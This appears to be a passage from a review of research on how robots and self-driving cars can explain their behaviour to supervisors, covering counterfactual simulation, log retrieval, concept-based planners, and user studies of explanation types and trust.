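In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. CEMA rewinds the scene to a point before the lane change and simulates it 100 times. The other vehicles' destinations and paths vary between simulations, according to the probabilities that the car's prediction software assigns to them. In each simulation, CEMA records whether the car changes lanes, what the other vehicles do, and results such as journey time.

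CEMA uses these records to find two kinds of reason for the lane change. To find the purpose, it compares average results with and without the lane change, and the largest difference is in the time to the destination. To find the cause, it fits a statistical model that predicts the lane change from the other vehicles' behaviour, and the slowing vehicle is an important predictor. CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers increased the traffic to 20 vehicles.

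The same approach would work in the corridor. Over 100 simulated visits with the robot's own sensor model, the scanner would raise 30 alarms, and the robot would go east only on those 30 visits. The corridor would be blocked on 21 of them, and on 4 of the 70 visits when the robot went west. Going east therefore has a correlation of 1 with an alarm but only about 0.68 with a real blockage, so the method would correctly pick the alarm as the better explanation.

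CEMA can also answer direct questions about other situations. In a scenario where the car merges in front of a stopped vehicle, the user asks what would happen if that vehicle went straight on. CEMA answers that the car would slow down and give way.

The researchers evaluated the explanations with people in the United States who watched animated videos rather than riding in a car or supervising one. 54 people wrote explanations of the car's behaviour, and another 200 then rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones from 1 to 5. CEMA's scored 0.16 points higher on average, but the difference was not significant. When the survey did not highlight which explanations were CEMA's, the difference was 0.22 points and significant.

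Half of the 200 participants answered questions about trust before seeing any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, a small but significant difference. It is unclear whether CEMA's explanations caused this difference, because only 5 of the 30 explanations available for each scenario came from CEMA. The study also did not test whether participants could predict what the car would do next.

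*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a later system in which a language model decides what to simulate. The model can add or remove a vehicle, or make one behave differently, and use the results to choose its next query. Across ten driving scenarios, this raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five language models tested. Another language model judged the correctness, so the result does not show that the explanations help people.

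### A robot in an entrance hall

In *What Would I Do If...?* (2024), Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested whether people could predict a robot's behaviour. They left a humanoid robot called ARI in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days. The robot tried to attract passers-by, and anyone who approached could take a short test on its tablet.

ARI's camera software estimates where each person is and how engaged they seem, based on their distance and whether they and the robot are looking at each other. The robot multiplies this engagement value by its confidence that it detected the person's body correctly. It greets the person with the highest score, or gives a general greeting if no score is high enough.

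Suppose person A has a confidence of 0.9 and an engagement of 0.5, which multiply to a score of 0.45, while person B scores 0.36. If both scores are high enough for a personal greeting, ARI greets A. It would have greeted B if A's engagement had been below 0.4, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The explanation software searches for thresholds like this one and keeps a variable only if every value on the other side of the threshold would have changed the decision.

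The test showed each participant a picture of the robot's latest decision, with a description that depended on their group:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Description only | "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." |
| Reason | The same, "because they were looking at me." |
| Reason and counterfactual | The same reason, then a statement that the robot would have approached Person B if Person A had been looking elsewhere |

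Participants then imagined that someone called Bob was also in the scene, for example two metres away and looking at the robot. They predicted what the robot would do if one fact about Bob were different. This fact was the same variable the explanation had used, such as where Bob was looking. Participants chose one of three possible decisions or "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.

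The researchers excluded 23 of the 115 test-takers for having interacted with the robot more than once. The other 92 were people the robot had tried to attract, not its supervisors. They were probably mostly science and engineering students, although the researchers did not collect personal details.

| Group | People | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 30 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
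| Reason | 31 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Love and colleagues report that people who received a reason predicted the robot's behaviour significantly better than those who received only a description. People who received a counterfactual as well as the reason did significantly worse than those who received the reason alone, and no better than those who received only a description. The researchers had expected the counterfactual to help.

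The averages are hard to reconcile with those tests. They correspond to about seven more right answers than wrong ones in the reason group, two more in the description group and one more in the counterfactual group. The two groups that received reasons differ by 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.23, so a simple comparison of the averages would not show a significant difference. The same is true of the reason and description groups. The experiment is valuable because real people met a working robot that generated its own explanations, but it is only weak evidence that reasons help or that counterfactuals cancel the benefit.

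If the effect is real, the extra sentence may have given people too much to take in or encouraged a false idea of the robot's intentions, as Love and colleagues suggest. For example, someone told that the robot would have greeted person C if C had been more engaged might conclude that it really wanted to talk to C and settled for A. The experiment did not measure mental effort or confusion, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

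The counterfactual may also have left out the information participants needed. It described the robot turning to person B if person A looked away, but the question was about Bob. To answer it, participants needed the general rule that the robot compares everyone's scores, which was not stated in the single example about A and B.

### Reasons and counterfactuals in a smart building

Trapp and colleagues compared the two forms of explanation in a study of 17 people they knew personally. Participants looked at slides of six confusing scenes in a home or office, such as a speaker that was on for no obvious reason, and ranked a reason, a counterfactual and no explanation. They did not supervise a robot or use a real building.

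Participants had no clear favourite between reasons and counterfactuals. They ranked reasons first slightly more often, but also last more often. At the end, they rated the language of the reasons much higher, at 4.24 out of 5 against 2.94 for counterfactuals. Ratings for content were almost equal, at 3.53 for reasons and 3.65 for counterfactuals, a difference that means little with 17 people.

The situation had a larger effect on which explanation participants preferred. They tended to prefer reasons when they were under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what was happening and the explanation included an action they could take.

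Some of these preferences may have come from the information in the explanations rather than their form. In one scene, the reason given for the speaker staying off was "because no rule was executed", while the counterfactual was that it would be on if there were no meeting. Only the counterfactual is useful to a person. In another scene, the reason given for a door being locked was that it was before 8:30 a.m., and the counterfactual was that it would be open if it were not before 8:30, which adds nothing and is harder to read.

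The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Love and colleagues added a counterfactual to a reason, which gave people more to read, while Trapp and colleagues offered either a reason or a counterfactual. A person in the office could also act on some of the counterfactuals, but a visitor in the entrance hall had no use for being told whom the robot would have greeted instead. Trapp and colleagues also asked which explanation people preferred, not whether it helped them predict anything.

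The corridor supervisor's situation is more like that of the person in the office. From "If I had put the chance of a blockage below 0.6, I would have gone west", the supervisor learns of a belief they can correct by telling the robot about the steam. They also get a rule for similar trips, which the sentence about persons A and B did not provide. An experiment could test whether such a rule helps by giving supervisors the 0.6 threshold and asking which way the robot would go at 0.65, but none of these studies did this.

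## Explanations from robots run by learned models

The inspection robot could state its 0.6 threshold because its software stored a probability and compared two travel times. Some newer robots make no comparison that anyone can look up, because they run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement.

Suppose a network of this kind controls the inspection robot. Several times a second, it receives the latest images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction "read the gauge", and it outputs the next short stretch of movement. Engineers trained the network on recordings of robots doing tasks, adjusting its internal values until the movements it output resembled the recorded ones. When steam comes into view, the robot turns east, although nobody wrote a rule about corridors.

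The original robot selected a plan π(*b*, *g*) from a belief *b* and a goal *g*. The new one computes:

movement = *f*(images, instruction)

The formula contains no belief or plan. The network may have learned something that works like a belief about the west corridor, but it would consist of many unlabelled internal values. There may be no route either, since a network that outputs one second of movement at a time can turn the robot east without first computing a route to the gauge.

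### What the records can still answer

| Kind | Available from records | Needs another model or a test | What a language model might invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity report | The instruction and the movements so far | The current step and the progress made | An intermediate goal |
| Sensing report | Camera images and joint positions | The names of objects in the images | That an object affected the movement |
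| Reason explanation | Only the inputs and the movement that followed | Which part of the input made the difference | A belief or a preference |
| Alternative-plan explanation | Earlier trips by the other route | A simulator that predicts this trip | An outcome, such as a number of minutes |

Using a learned model affects the activity report least, because the supervisor supplied the goal and the robot can log it. But the log does not show that the network is using the instruction. If most of the robots in the training recordings turned east at this junction, the network might turn east whatever the instruction. An engineer can check by changing the instruction to "inspect the pump in the west corridor" and running the network again on the same images.

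Separate software can produce a sensing report by naming the objects in the robot's images, but this doesn't show how the controller interpreted them. For example, the software might correctly label a cloud as steam while the controller reacts to it as it would to a wall.

An alternative-plan explanation needs a simulator, because the network outputs movements but doesn't predict their results. Situation counterfactuals can be easier to compute than before. An engineer can edit the steam out of the stored images and see what the network does, without knowing how it represents the scene.

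Explanations of why a robot acted carry the greatest risk of the invented answers that Wachowiak and colleagues warn about. If someone asks why an inspection robot avoided a corridor, a language model could answer "there was an obstacle" without seeing any data from the trip. It would give the same answer if the robot had turned east only because it usually did.

### Retrieving answers from logs

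Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Autonomy*, give the language model data to work from. Their system uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that software looks up relevant text before the language model writes an answer:

1. The software stores passages from the robot's logs in a database, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the supervisor's question into numbers in the same way.
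3. It retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.
4. The language model writes an answer based on those passages.

The researchers tried the system on a navigation test from the European Robotics League, a robotics competition, and asked technical users to rate its explanations in a questionnaire. Such ratings measure faithfulness only if the raters also check each explanation against the causes of the robot's behaviour.

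Retrieval can fail without the answer showing it. If the original inspection robot's supervisor asks "Why did you go east?", the log entries closest to the question may be "Plan chosen: east corridor" and "Action started: walk through the east corridor". The entry that explains the choice is about the west corridor, so the software may miss it, and the language model then has to leave out the reason or guess.

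*Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from Wachowiak's group that uses a language model to choose the log entries for an explanation. A task planner produces the robot's plan, and a logging interface attaches other evidence to each step, such as feedback from the navigation software or a heatmap showing which parts of an image mattered. The language model selects the steps relevant to the question and combines their logs into an answer with text and pictures.

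The researchers tested the selection on 180 questions about six plans. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of selected steps that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant steps that the software selects):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question concerns two steps and the software selects both plus one irrelevant step, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The language model scored 0.91. A method that compares lists of numbers, as in step 3 above, takes less computation but scored 0.62, and a method based on keywords and grammar scored 0.02. In a preliminary study, 30 people tended to prefer the combined answers to raw logs and to explanations from the planner alone.

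The score of 0.91 measures success at finding the right steps. An answer can still misdescribe those steps, and people's preferences do not show whether it does.

Both systems also depend on what the robot recorded. The 2026 system attaches its evidence to the steps of a plan, but a vision-language-action model may not have a plan. Its log might contain only images, joint positions and an instruction, in which case a better search would still not find the reason for an action.

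### Templates or free wording

A designer who has the right log entries must still decide how to word them. *Templated vs. Generative* (LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues, 2024) compares explanations from a language model with explanations from fixed templates, both for a robot that runs on a behaviour tree.

With a template such as "I could not [action] because [condition]", the software fills both gaps from the tree. Every fact in the sentence then has a source, although the source may be wrong. A language model can answer questions that nobody wrote a template for, but it can also add a phrase such as "to save battery power" that no log entry supports. One safeguard would be to make the model link each claim to a log entry and to delete any claim without a link.

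Designers can also check whether a language model is guessing by replacing words in the log, such as "corridor" and "obstacle", with made-up ones. A model that relies on the log entries should give the same explanation in the new vocabulary, but one that relies on what usually happens in corridors will struggle to do so.

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) combines the two approaches. An ontology, which is a structured description of things and their relationships, supplies the facts, and a language model puts them into words.

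### Reasoning written before the robot moves

Some vision-language-action models produce a record of their own. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in 2025, can write out reasoning in ordinary language before it acts. A robot of this kind might write "The west corridor looks blocked, so I should turn east" and then turn. The network computes two things:

text = *g*(images, instruction)

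movement = *f*(images, instruction, text)

Saving the text the network writes before the robot moves gives a supervisor a timestamped record of something close to a belief. The text could have influenced the movement, which an explanation written afterwards could not. But the network also uses the images directly to choose the movement, so the robot's movement can differ from what the text describes.

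*GridDriver* (2026) describes a driving model that predicts a car's path and a written explanation together from a top-down representation of the scene. The researchers altered the language and found that it influenced the planned path, but the model still had trouble connecting its words to what was in view and keeping its reasoning consistent. The model ran in real time on a research vehicle, but only open-loop, meaning that its planned paths did not steer the vehicle.

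When a learned model produces a path and an explanation together, the explanation may not account for the path. A supervisor should treat the explanation only as evidence about the decision until someone has tested how strongly the robot's movement depends on that text.

### A car that has to use named concepts

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving-car company Motional take a stricter approach with their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), published in *Nature* in September 2026. It forces the car's planning software to make its decisions through concepts that people can read.

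MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026) explains how it works. The early stages of the planner, a neural network, turn camera and laser data into an internal summary of the scene. CW-Net converts the summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The final stage then has to use these concepts to choose the car's path, while a display shows them to the person in the car. Roughly:

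path = *h*(concepts), where concepts = *c*(scene)

The researchers taught CW-Net the concepts with 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes, and also trained it to imitate the decisions of existing planners. Tomov, one of the researchers, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that its driving performance was within 1% of leading planners'. Planners with similar average performance can still make different decisions, so the display explains the planner with CW-Net inside it, and may not explain what the original planner would have done in the same scene.

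The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional test car with a safety driver, who supervises the car and can take over. They used an experimental planner with known gaps. On one occasion, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle.

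This is the closest real counterpart to the steam in the corridor. The explanation was useful because it reported a false belief instead of a sensible reason for stopping, but it did not show what in the scene had led the network to infer a vehicle. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's training data.

In another test, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist until the display showed otherwise. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over. After seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

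Tomov adds that the car as a whole had detected the cyclist correctly. A sensing report of "cyclist ahead" would therefore have been true, but it would have strengthened the driver's mistaken assumption. CW-Net explains the planner but not the emergency brakes, so the researchers needed further analysis to find out what had stopped the car. A robot with a backup system should log which system issued each command, so that its explanation covers the right one.

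These incidents show what faithful explanations can reveal, but each concerns a particular car and driver. The researchers also ran larger online studies with non-experts, using real driving situations from Las Vegas. The explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of what the car would do, although the participants were not supervising a car on the road.

### What concept names can hide

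Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage acts only on the concepts. This guarantees that the concept scores affect the path, though a score may not mean exactly what its label suggests.

A separate MIT News article about image classifiers describes a problem called information leakage, in which a model given a set of concepts also uses other information it has learned. One researcher quoted there warns that "the model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". For example, a driving network could learn to score "close to cyclist" slightly higher at wet junctions, and its final stage could learn to brake harder in response, but the display would still show only "close to cyclist".

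The designers must also choose the concepts. If their list includes "corridor blocked" but not "steam", an explanation could accurately report what the robot believes even though that belief is false.

Another option is to leave the controller unchanged and build a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates it. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* uses surrogates to explain remote robots. A surrogate's explanation is faithful only when the surrogate and the robot choose the same action for the same reason. If they agree on 95% of trips, the other 5% may well be the unusual trips that a supervisor asks about.

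### Changing the stated cause

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. Removing the traffic cone disproved the driver's explanation this way, without proving CW-Net's. An engineer could test CW-Net's explanation by setting the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and checking whether the planner chose a path that kept going.

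For the inspection robot, the engineer can do something similar with stored images and text. The network may include some randomness, so each version needs many runs. The results might look like this:

| Input | Runs in which the robot turns east, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original images and reasoning text | 90 |
| Text changed to "the west corridor is clear" | 85 |
| Steam edited out, and the network writes new text | 12 |
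| Same-sized patch of bare wall edited instead | 89 |

In these invented figures, changing the text shifts the result by only 5 percentage points. "I turned because the west corridor looked blocked" would then be a poor account of the decision, even though it sounds right and the robot wrote it before turning. Removing the steam shifts the result by 78 points, so something about the cloud did cause the turn. The last row checks whether the network is simply reacting to signs of editing.

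A large effect would not make the text true. A robot that always follows its own written reasoning can still write that a corridor is blocked when it is only full of steam. A small effect also doesn't always rule out a cause. If a pallet had stood behind the steam, the robot might still have gone east with either one removed, much as Kaspar's shut eyes hid the effect of the fallen picture.

The test works only on specific claims. An engineer can remove a cone or a cloud that the robot gives as its reason, but "I judged the east corridor to be more suitable" mentions nothing that could be removed. Explanations this vague are hard to disprove, which is a reason to distrust them.

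### Predicting new behaviour

A second test measures whether an explanation helps people predict what the system will do in a new case. Love and colleagues used it with the robot in the entrance hall. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth applied it to text models, which answer questions and don't control robots.

The models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and explained their answers. In the human study, 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how it would answer a changed version of the question. They did this both without and with the explanation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The instructions called the model a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer, not to give their own.

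| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changing a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Three sets of changes by language models, averaged | 53.3% | 53.0% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. That difference could easily be due to chance. Participants made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice may also have contributed.

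Hong and Roth conclude more positively that explanations consistently improve predictions. Their stronger evidence comes from language models used in place of human readers. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so its gains don't reliably indicate how much explanations help people.

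The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when GPT-4 stated a rule that also covered the new question, because people could apply it. When GPT-4 mentioned a persuasive detail that did not determine its next answer, some people switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant used the comparison to predict GPT-4's answer about police officers.

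The result is a reason to be cautious about judging a robot's explanations by how confident they make people feel, although GPT-4 was already an old model by 2026 and a question about Aristotle is very different from one about a robot's choice of corridor.

Prediction is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. The explanation "I always go east when I see grey" might let a supervisor predict every detour even if the network was responding to the shape of the cloud. An accurate account of thousands of internal values would be faithful but help nobody. Prediction tests whether a person can use an explanation, while changing the stated cause and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes tests whether the explanation is right.

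### A robot arm that names what it is unsure about

A robot run by a learned model can sometimes give a useful answer about what it doesn't know. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table. People demonstrated the task by moving the arm by hand, and the robot inferred what they cared about from these demonstrations.

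Its software did this with a list of measurable features: how upright the mug was, how high it was above the table, and how far it was from a laptop and from a person. It gave each feature a weight, θ, and scored a path by adding up the weighted features. A demonstrator may not pay equal attention to all of them, so the software also used an attention value, β, for each feature. The probability that someone demonstrates a path is then:

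P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

Here φᵢ(path) is the total of feature *i* along the path. If βᵢ is zero, θᵢ has no effect on the probability, so the demonstrations provide no information about whether feature *i* matters. A person whose paths pass the laptop at widely varying distances may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on the mug.

The software looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations and picks the set of features the person most likely neglected. It then fills in a template: "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The person gives more demonstrations with that feature in mind. In simulation, this usually recovered the person's preferences with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features.

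Twelve people with moderate experience of robots tried three versions with a real robot arm. In one, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first showed the path it would currently take. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. All the participants knew the four aims beforehand. The change in reward below is the average change in how well the learned behaviour met those aims, where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test paths.

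| Robot's request | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Shows its current path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Names the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature led to significantly better learning than either alternative (p < 0.001), though the improvement was only about 2% of the scale. Workload and preference did not differ significantly.

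The improvement also depended on how the software weighted the new demonstrations. When the robot named a feature, the software gave the demonstrations a high attention value for that feature and low values for the rest. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made the learned behaviour slightly worse (−0.017). People concentrating on the laptop were less consistent about the other aims, and without the weighting, the software would infer that those aims mattered less. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three versions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

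The explanation therefore helped partly by giving the robot information about what the person was attending to. It also changed what people did. Most reported emphasising the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot's current path often misidentified the problem.

The participants in this study were teaching a robot rather than supervising one. The robot always named the right feature, so the study does not show what happens when a robot names the wrong one. The method also needs a list of features with names people understand, and a network that maps images directly to movement does not provide one.

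### When there is no faithful answer

If a robot cannot find out why it acted, its designers can let it give a plausible reason, no reason or an incomplete one.

The case against giving plausible but invented reasons is strongest for supervisors, because they act on what they hear. A supervisor who accepts an invented reason sees no need to check the camera image or take over. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations made people much more confident but barely improved their predictions. Such confidence in a robot's explanation could delay an intervention. An invented reason can also lead an engineer to repair the wrong part.

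Giving no explanation also carries a risk, because people may supply a wrong one themselves. Without any explanation from the car, the driver in Motional's tests blamed the cone and assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist.

An incomplete answer can still direct them to the evidence. The inspection robot might report: "You asked me to read the gauge. I turned east when a grey area appeared in the west corridor. I have no record of why." If an engineer had run the tests in the table, it could add: "I turned east in 90 of 100 test runs with the grey area present, and in 12 of 100 with it edited out." The supervisor can see which parts come from the log and which from a test, and someone who knows about the valve will probably recognise the grey area as steam.

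People may stop asking for explanations if a robot often replies "I have no record of why." A robot run by a learned model can also fail to account for steam, as the original robot did, and so leave out the most important limit.

An incomplete answer is still better here, provided it includes the image. The supervisor has three minutes after the turn in which going back would save time, so the robot should send the picture of the west corridor without waiting for the tests to finish.

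## Which explanations help people, and when to give them

A picture of the steam helps only if it leads the supervisor to turn the robot round in time. Few studies directly measure whether an explanation leads to the right action. Most use one or more of the substitute measures below, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it would show in the corridor |
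|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Ask what the robot will do next | Whether the supervisor expects the same detour tomorrow |
| Task performance | Count correct decisions and errors, or time the task | Whether the supervisor turns the robot round |
| Situation awareness | Stop the task and ask about it | Whether the supervisor knows where the robot is and when it will arrive |
| Satisfaction | Ask people to rate the explanation | Whether the supervisor likes the answer |
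| Trust | Ask people to rate the robot, or count how often they follow it | Whether the supervisor accepts the detour |
| Workload | Ask people to rate their effort, or time their responses | Whether the supervisor has attention left for other work |

Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) tested it by pausing the robot at three points in a task, blanking the participant's headset display and asking six questions, three about the robot and three about the surroundings. Participants had to answer from memory, so the method measured what they had already taken in.

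Trust ratings are easy to misread. Suppose a robot makes 100 route decisions, of which 80 are right, and a supervisor accepts or rejects each one. In these invented figures, explanations make the supervisor readier to accept everything:

| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions rejected | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 87 |
| With explanations | 79 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 84 |

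The supervisor now follows the robot 94 times instead of 77 and would probably report more trust, but makes more mistakes. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) therefore treats calibration as a relationship between people's trust in a system and what the system can do in the conditions they encounter.

### Four kinds of caption for a self-driving car

Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, compared four kinds of explanation with 101 participants in the UK. They imagined being passengers in a self-driving car as they looked at 24 traffic scenes, each a series of still pictures with captions. The scenes showed normal traffic, near misses, collisions and encounters with emergency vehicles. They had right-hand traffic and some invented road signs, which limited the advantage of experienced British drivers.

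Each person saw only one kind of caption. They then took a 30-question quiz on scenes without captions. Ten questions asked who had or had not broken a road rule, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which of four statements best fitted the scene. Someone guessing at random would score 7.5 on average.

| Caption | What it contained | People | Quiz score | Rating of explanations (1 to 5) |
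|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | The action and the reasons for it | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why Not | The reasons the car did not do something else | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What If | The result of an action, without reasons | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | The action, without reasons | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The Why Not group scored significantly higher on the quiz than the What If and What groups. It also scored significantly higher than the Why group on the questions about rule-breaking and the car's next action, but Omeiza does not report a significant difference between the two in total score. The Why group, however, rated its explanations significantly higher than any other group did, so a designer who chose captions by their ratings would have picked a different kind from one who chose by quiz scores. Across all participants, quiz scores and ratings were only weakly correlated (0.19, p = 0.051).

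The kind of caption made a significant difference in collisions and encounters with emergency vehicles, but not in normal traffic or near misses. This is a reason to focus explanations on unusual events.

Changes in trust did not differ significantly between the groups and had almost no correlation with quiz scores (0.037). Trust mostly fell, and fewer people wanted to travel in self-driving cars afterwards. This may have been a sensible reaction, since some scenes showed the car in a collision. The change is also hard to interpret because one statement in the questionnaire before the captions was about currently having confidence in self-driving cars, while its counterpart afterwards was about having *increased* confidence. Someone whose high confidence had not changed could agree with the first and disagree with the second, which would count as a fall in trust.

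### Why "Why Not" did well

The Why Not group may have done well because contrastive explanations suit the way people think, as Miller's work suggests. It may also have done well because its captions contained more of what the quiz tested. For near misses and collisions, the Why Not template ended with an emphatic statement of the road rule, while the Why template only mentioned how someone had broken it.

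For emergency vehicles, the Why Not group scored significantly higher than the Why group (p < 0.001), even though both templates included the circumstances and a justification. Extra content therefore does not easily explain the difference, and the contrastive form may have helped. However, the handwritten captions could have differed in ways the templates do not show.

The low What If score is weak evidence against alternative-plan explanations. The What If captions followed the pattern "if we do this, that will happen", but a third of the quiz was about rule-breaking. A passenger who learns that driving on would cause a crash still does not know which car had right of way.

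Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues conclude from the study in *Why Not Explain?* that causal explanations improved people's understanding. That holds for the Why and Why Not captions, but the What If captions, which the thesis also classes as causal, produced the lowest average score.

"What" captions correspond roughly to activity reports, although one of Omeiza's examples also gives a purpose: "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle." Every group received captions of some kind, so the study does not show whether these were better than no captions. No group received a sensing report.

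The researchers also wrote every caption by hand, knowing what had happened in the scene, whereas a robot has to rely on beliefs that may be false.

### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

People who are busy controlling a vehicle have less time for explanations than people looking at pictures. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested very short messages on 64 students in a driving simulator. The students did the driving, but the car braked automatically when something such as a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, a voice gave one of three messages or, for a control group, there was no message:

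- "Car is braking", which the researchers call a "how" message
- "Obstacle ahead", which they call a "why" message
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", which combines the two

The first is an activity report. The second is worded as a sensing report, but it also explains why the car acts, because any driver knows why a car would brake for an obstacle.

Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, going over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times on the 12-kilometre course. Drivers who were also told about the obstacle did so an average of 1.06 times. When the car did not announce its braking, mentioning the obstacle made no difference to how well people drove.

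The combined message was the safest, but it gave drivers the most negative feelings. They felt most positive with "Obstacle ahead" alone. Messages that mentioned the obstacle also made drivers more accepting of the car (24.3 against 21.4, apparently out of 40). Koo and colleagues suggest that the combined message gave people too much to process, and that "Car is braking" encouraged them to leave responsibility to the car, but they tested neither explanation.

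The safety result is less certain than the reported p < 0.01 suggests. The researchers measured six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only road-edge excursions differed significantly. Measuring six aspects makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance.

*Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a dissertation with four experiments, likewise found that advance alerts reduced drivers' anxiety but too much information overwhelmed them. Two of the experiments used a real car on public roads. The inspection robot's supervisor has three minutes rather than one second, so a combined message such as "Going east because the laser detected an obstacle in the west corridor" should be manageable. A supervisor watching several robots might be in a situation more like the driver's.

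### Adding information in layers

Designers of displays for supervisors often use the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT. It divides information into three levels that match the parts of situation awareness, and each level adds to the one before:

| Level | Adds | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and action | "Walking east to read the gauge." |
| 2 | Reasons | "The west corridor is probably blocked." |
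| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | "I expect to arrive in 9 minutes. Going west had a 0.3 chance of taking only 4." |

In 2016, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* reported an experiment in which people directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent. For each mission, the agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency. More transparency improved performance without increasing workload or response times, although earlier research had found increases in both.

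This is stronger evidence about supervision than the car captions, because participants had to choose a plan and give orders. But the layers are cumulative, so people who see projected outcomes also see the reasons. An improvement at level 3 therefore does not show that projections would help without reasons, or that explaining alternative plans is more useful than explaining reasons.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies of SAT displays. Trust increased as the displays became more transparent, but adding information about uncertainty did not increase it further. This is reasonable, since learning that a forecast may be wrong gives people no reason to trust it more.

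The benefits may not extend to every kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant control. Transparency improved people's performance in the first two, where the automation worked on individual components, but not in the third, where software took over whole procedures and had its own displays. An inspection robot that plans and completes a trip by itself is more like the software in the third experiment.

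*Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022) studied a simulated search-and-rescue team in which a person's instructions took effect only after a delay. Explanations improved participants' overall situation awareness, particularly their grasp of what would happen next, but did not significantly affect how much control they felt they had. Participants preferred counterfactual explanations to those that only described consequences.

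### What ships' officers made of explanations

Officers who oversee automatic collision avoidance on ships do much the same job as robot supervisors, because they either accept the manoeuvre the system proposes or take over. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, found that navigators preferred information that helped them foresee what would happen next. However, this information did not improve every level of their situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions.

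Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, gave officers contrastive explanations. Their planner scores each possible course by adding up separate costs, such as collision risk, breaches of the rules for ships and departures from the planned route. It proposes the course with the lowest total. To explain the proposal, the software compares it with the original route and with one other manoeuvre, such as slowing down. In each comparison, it picks the cost *f* with the largest value of:

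f(alternative) − f(proposal)

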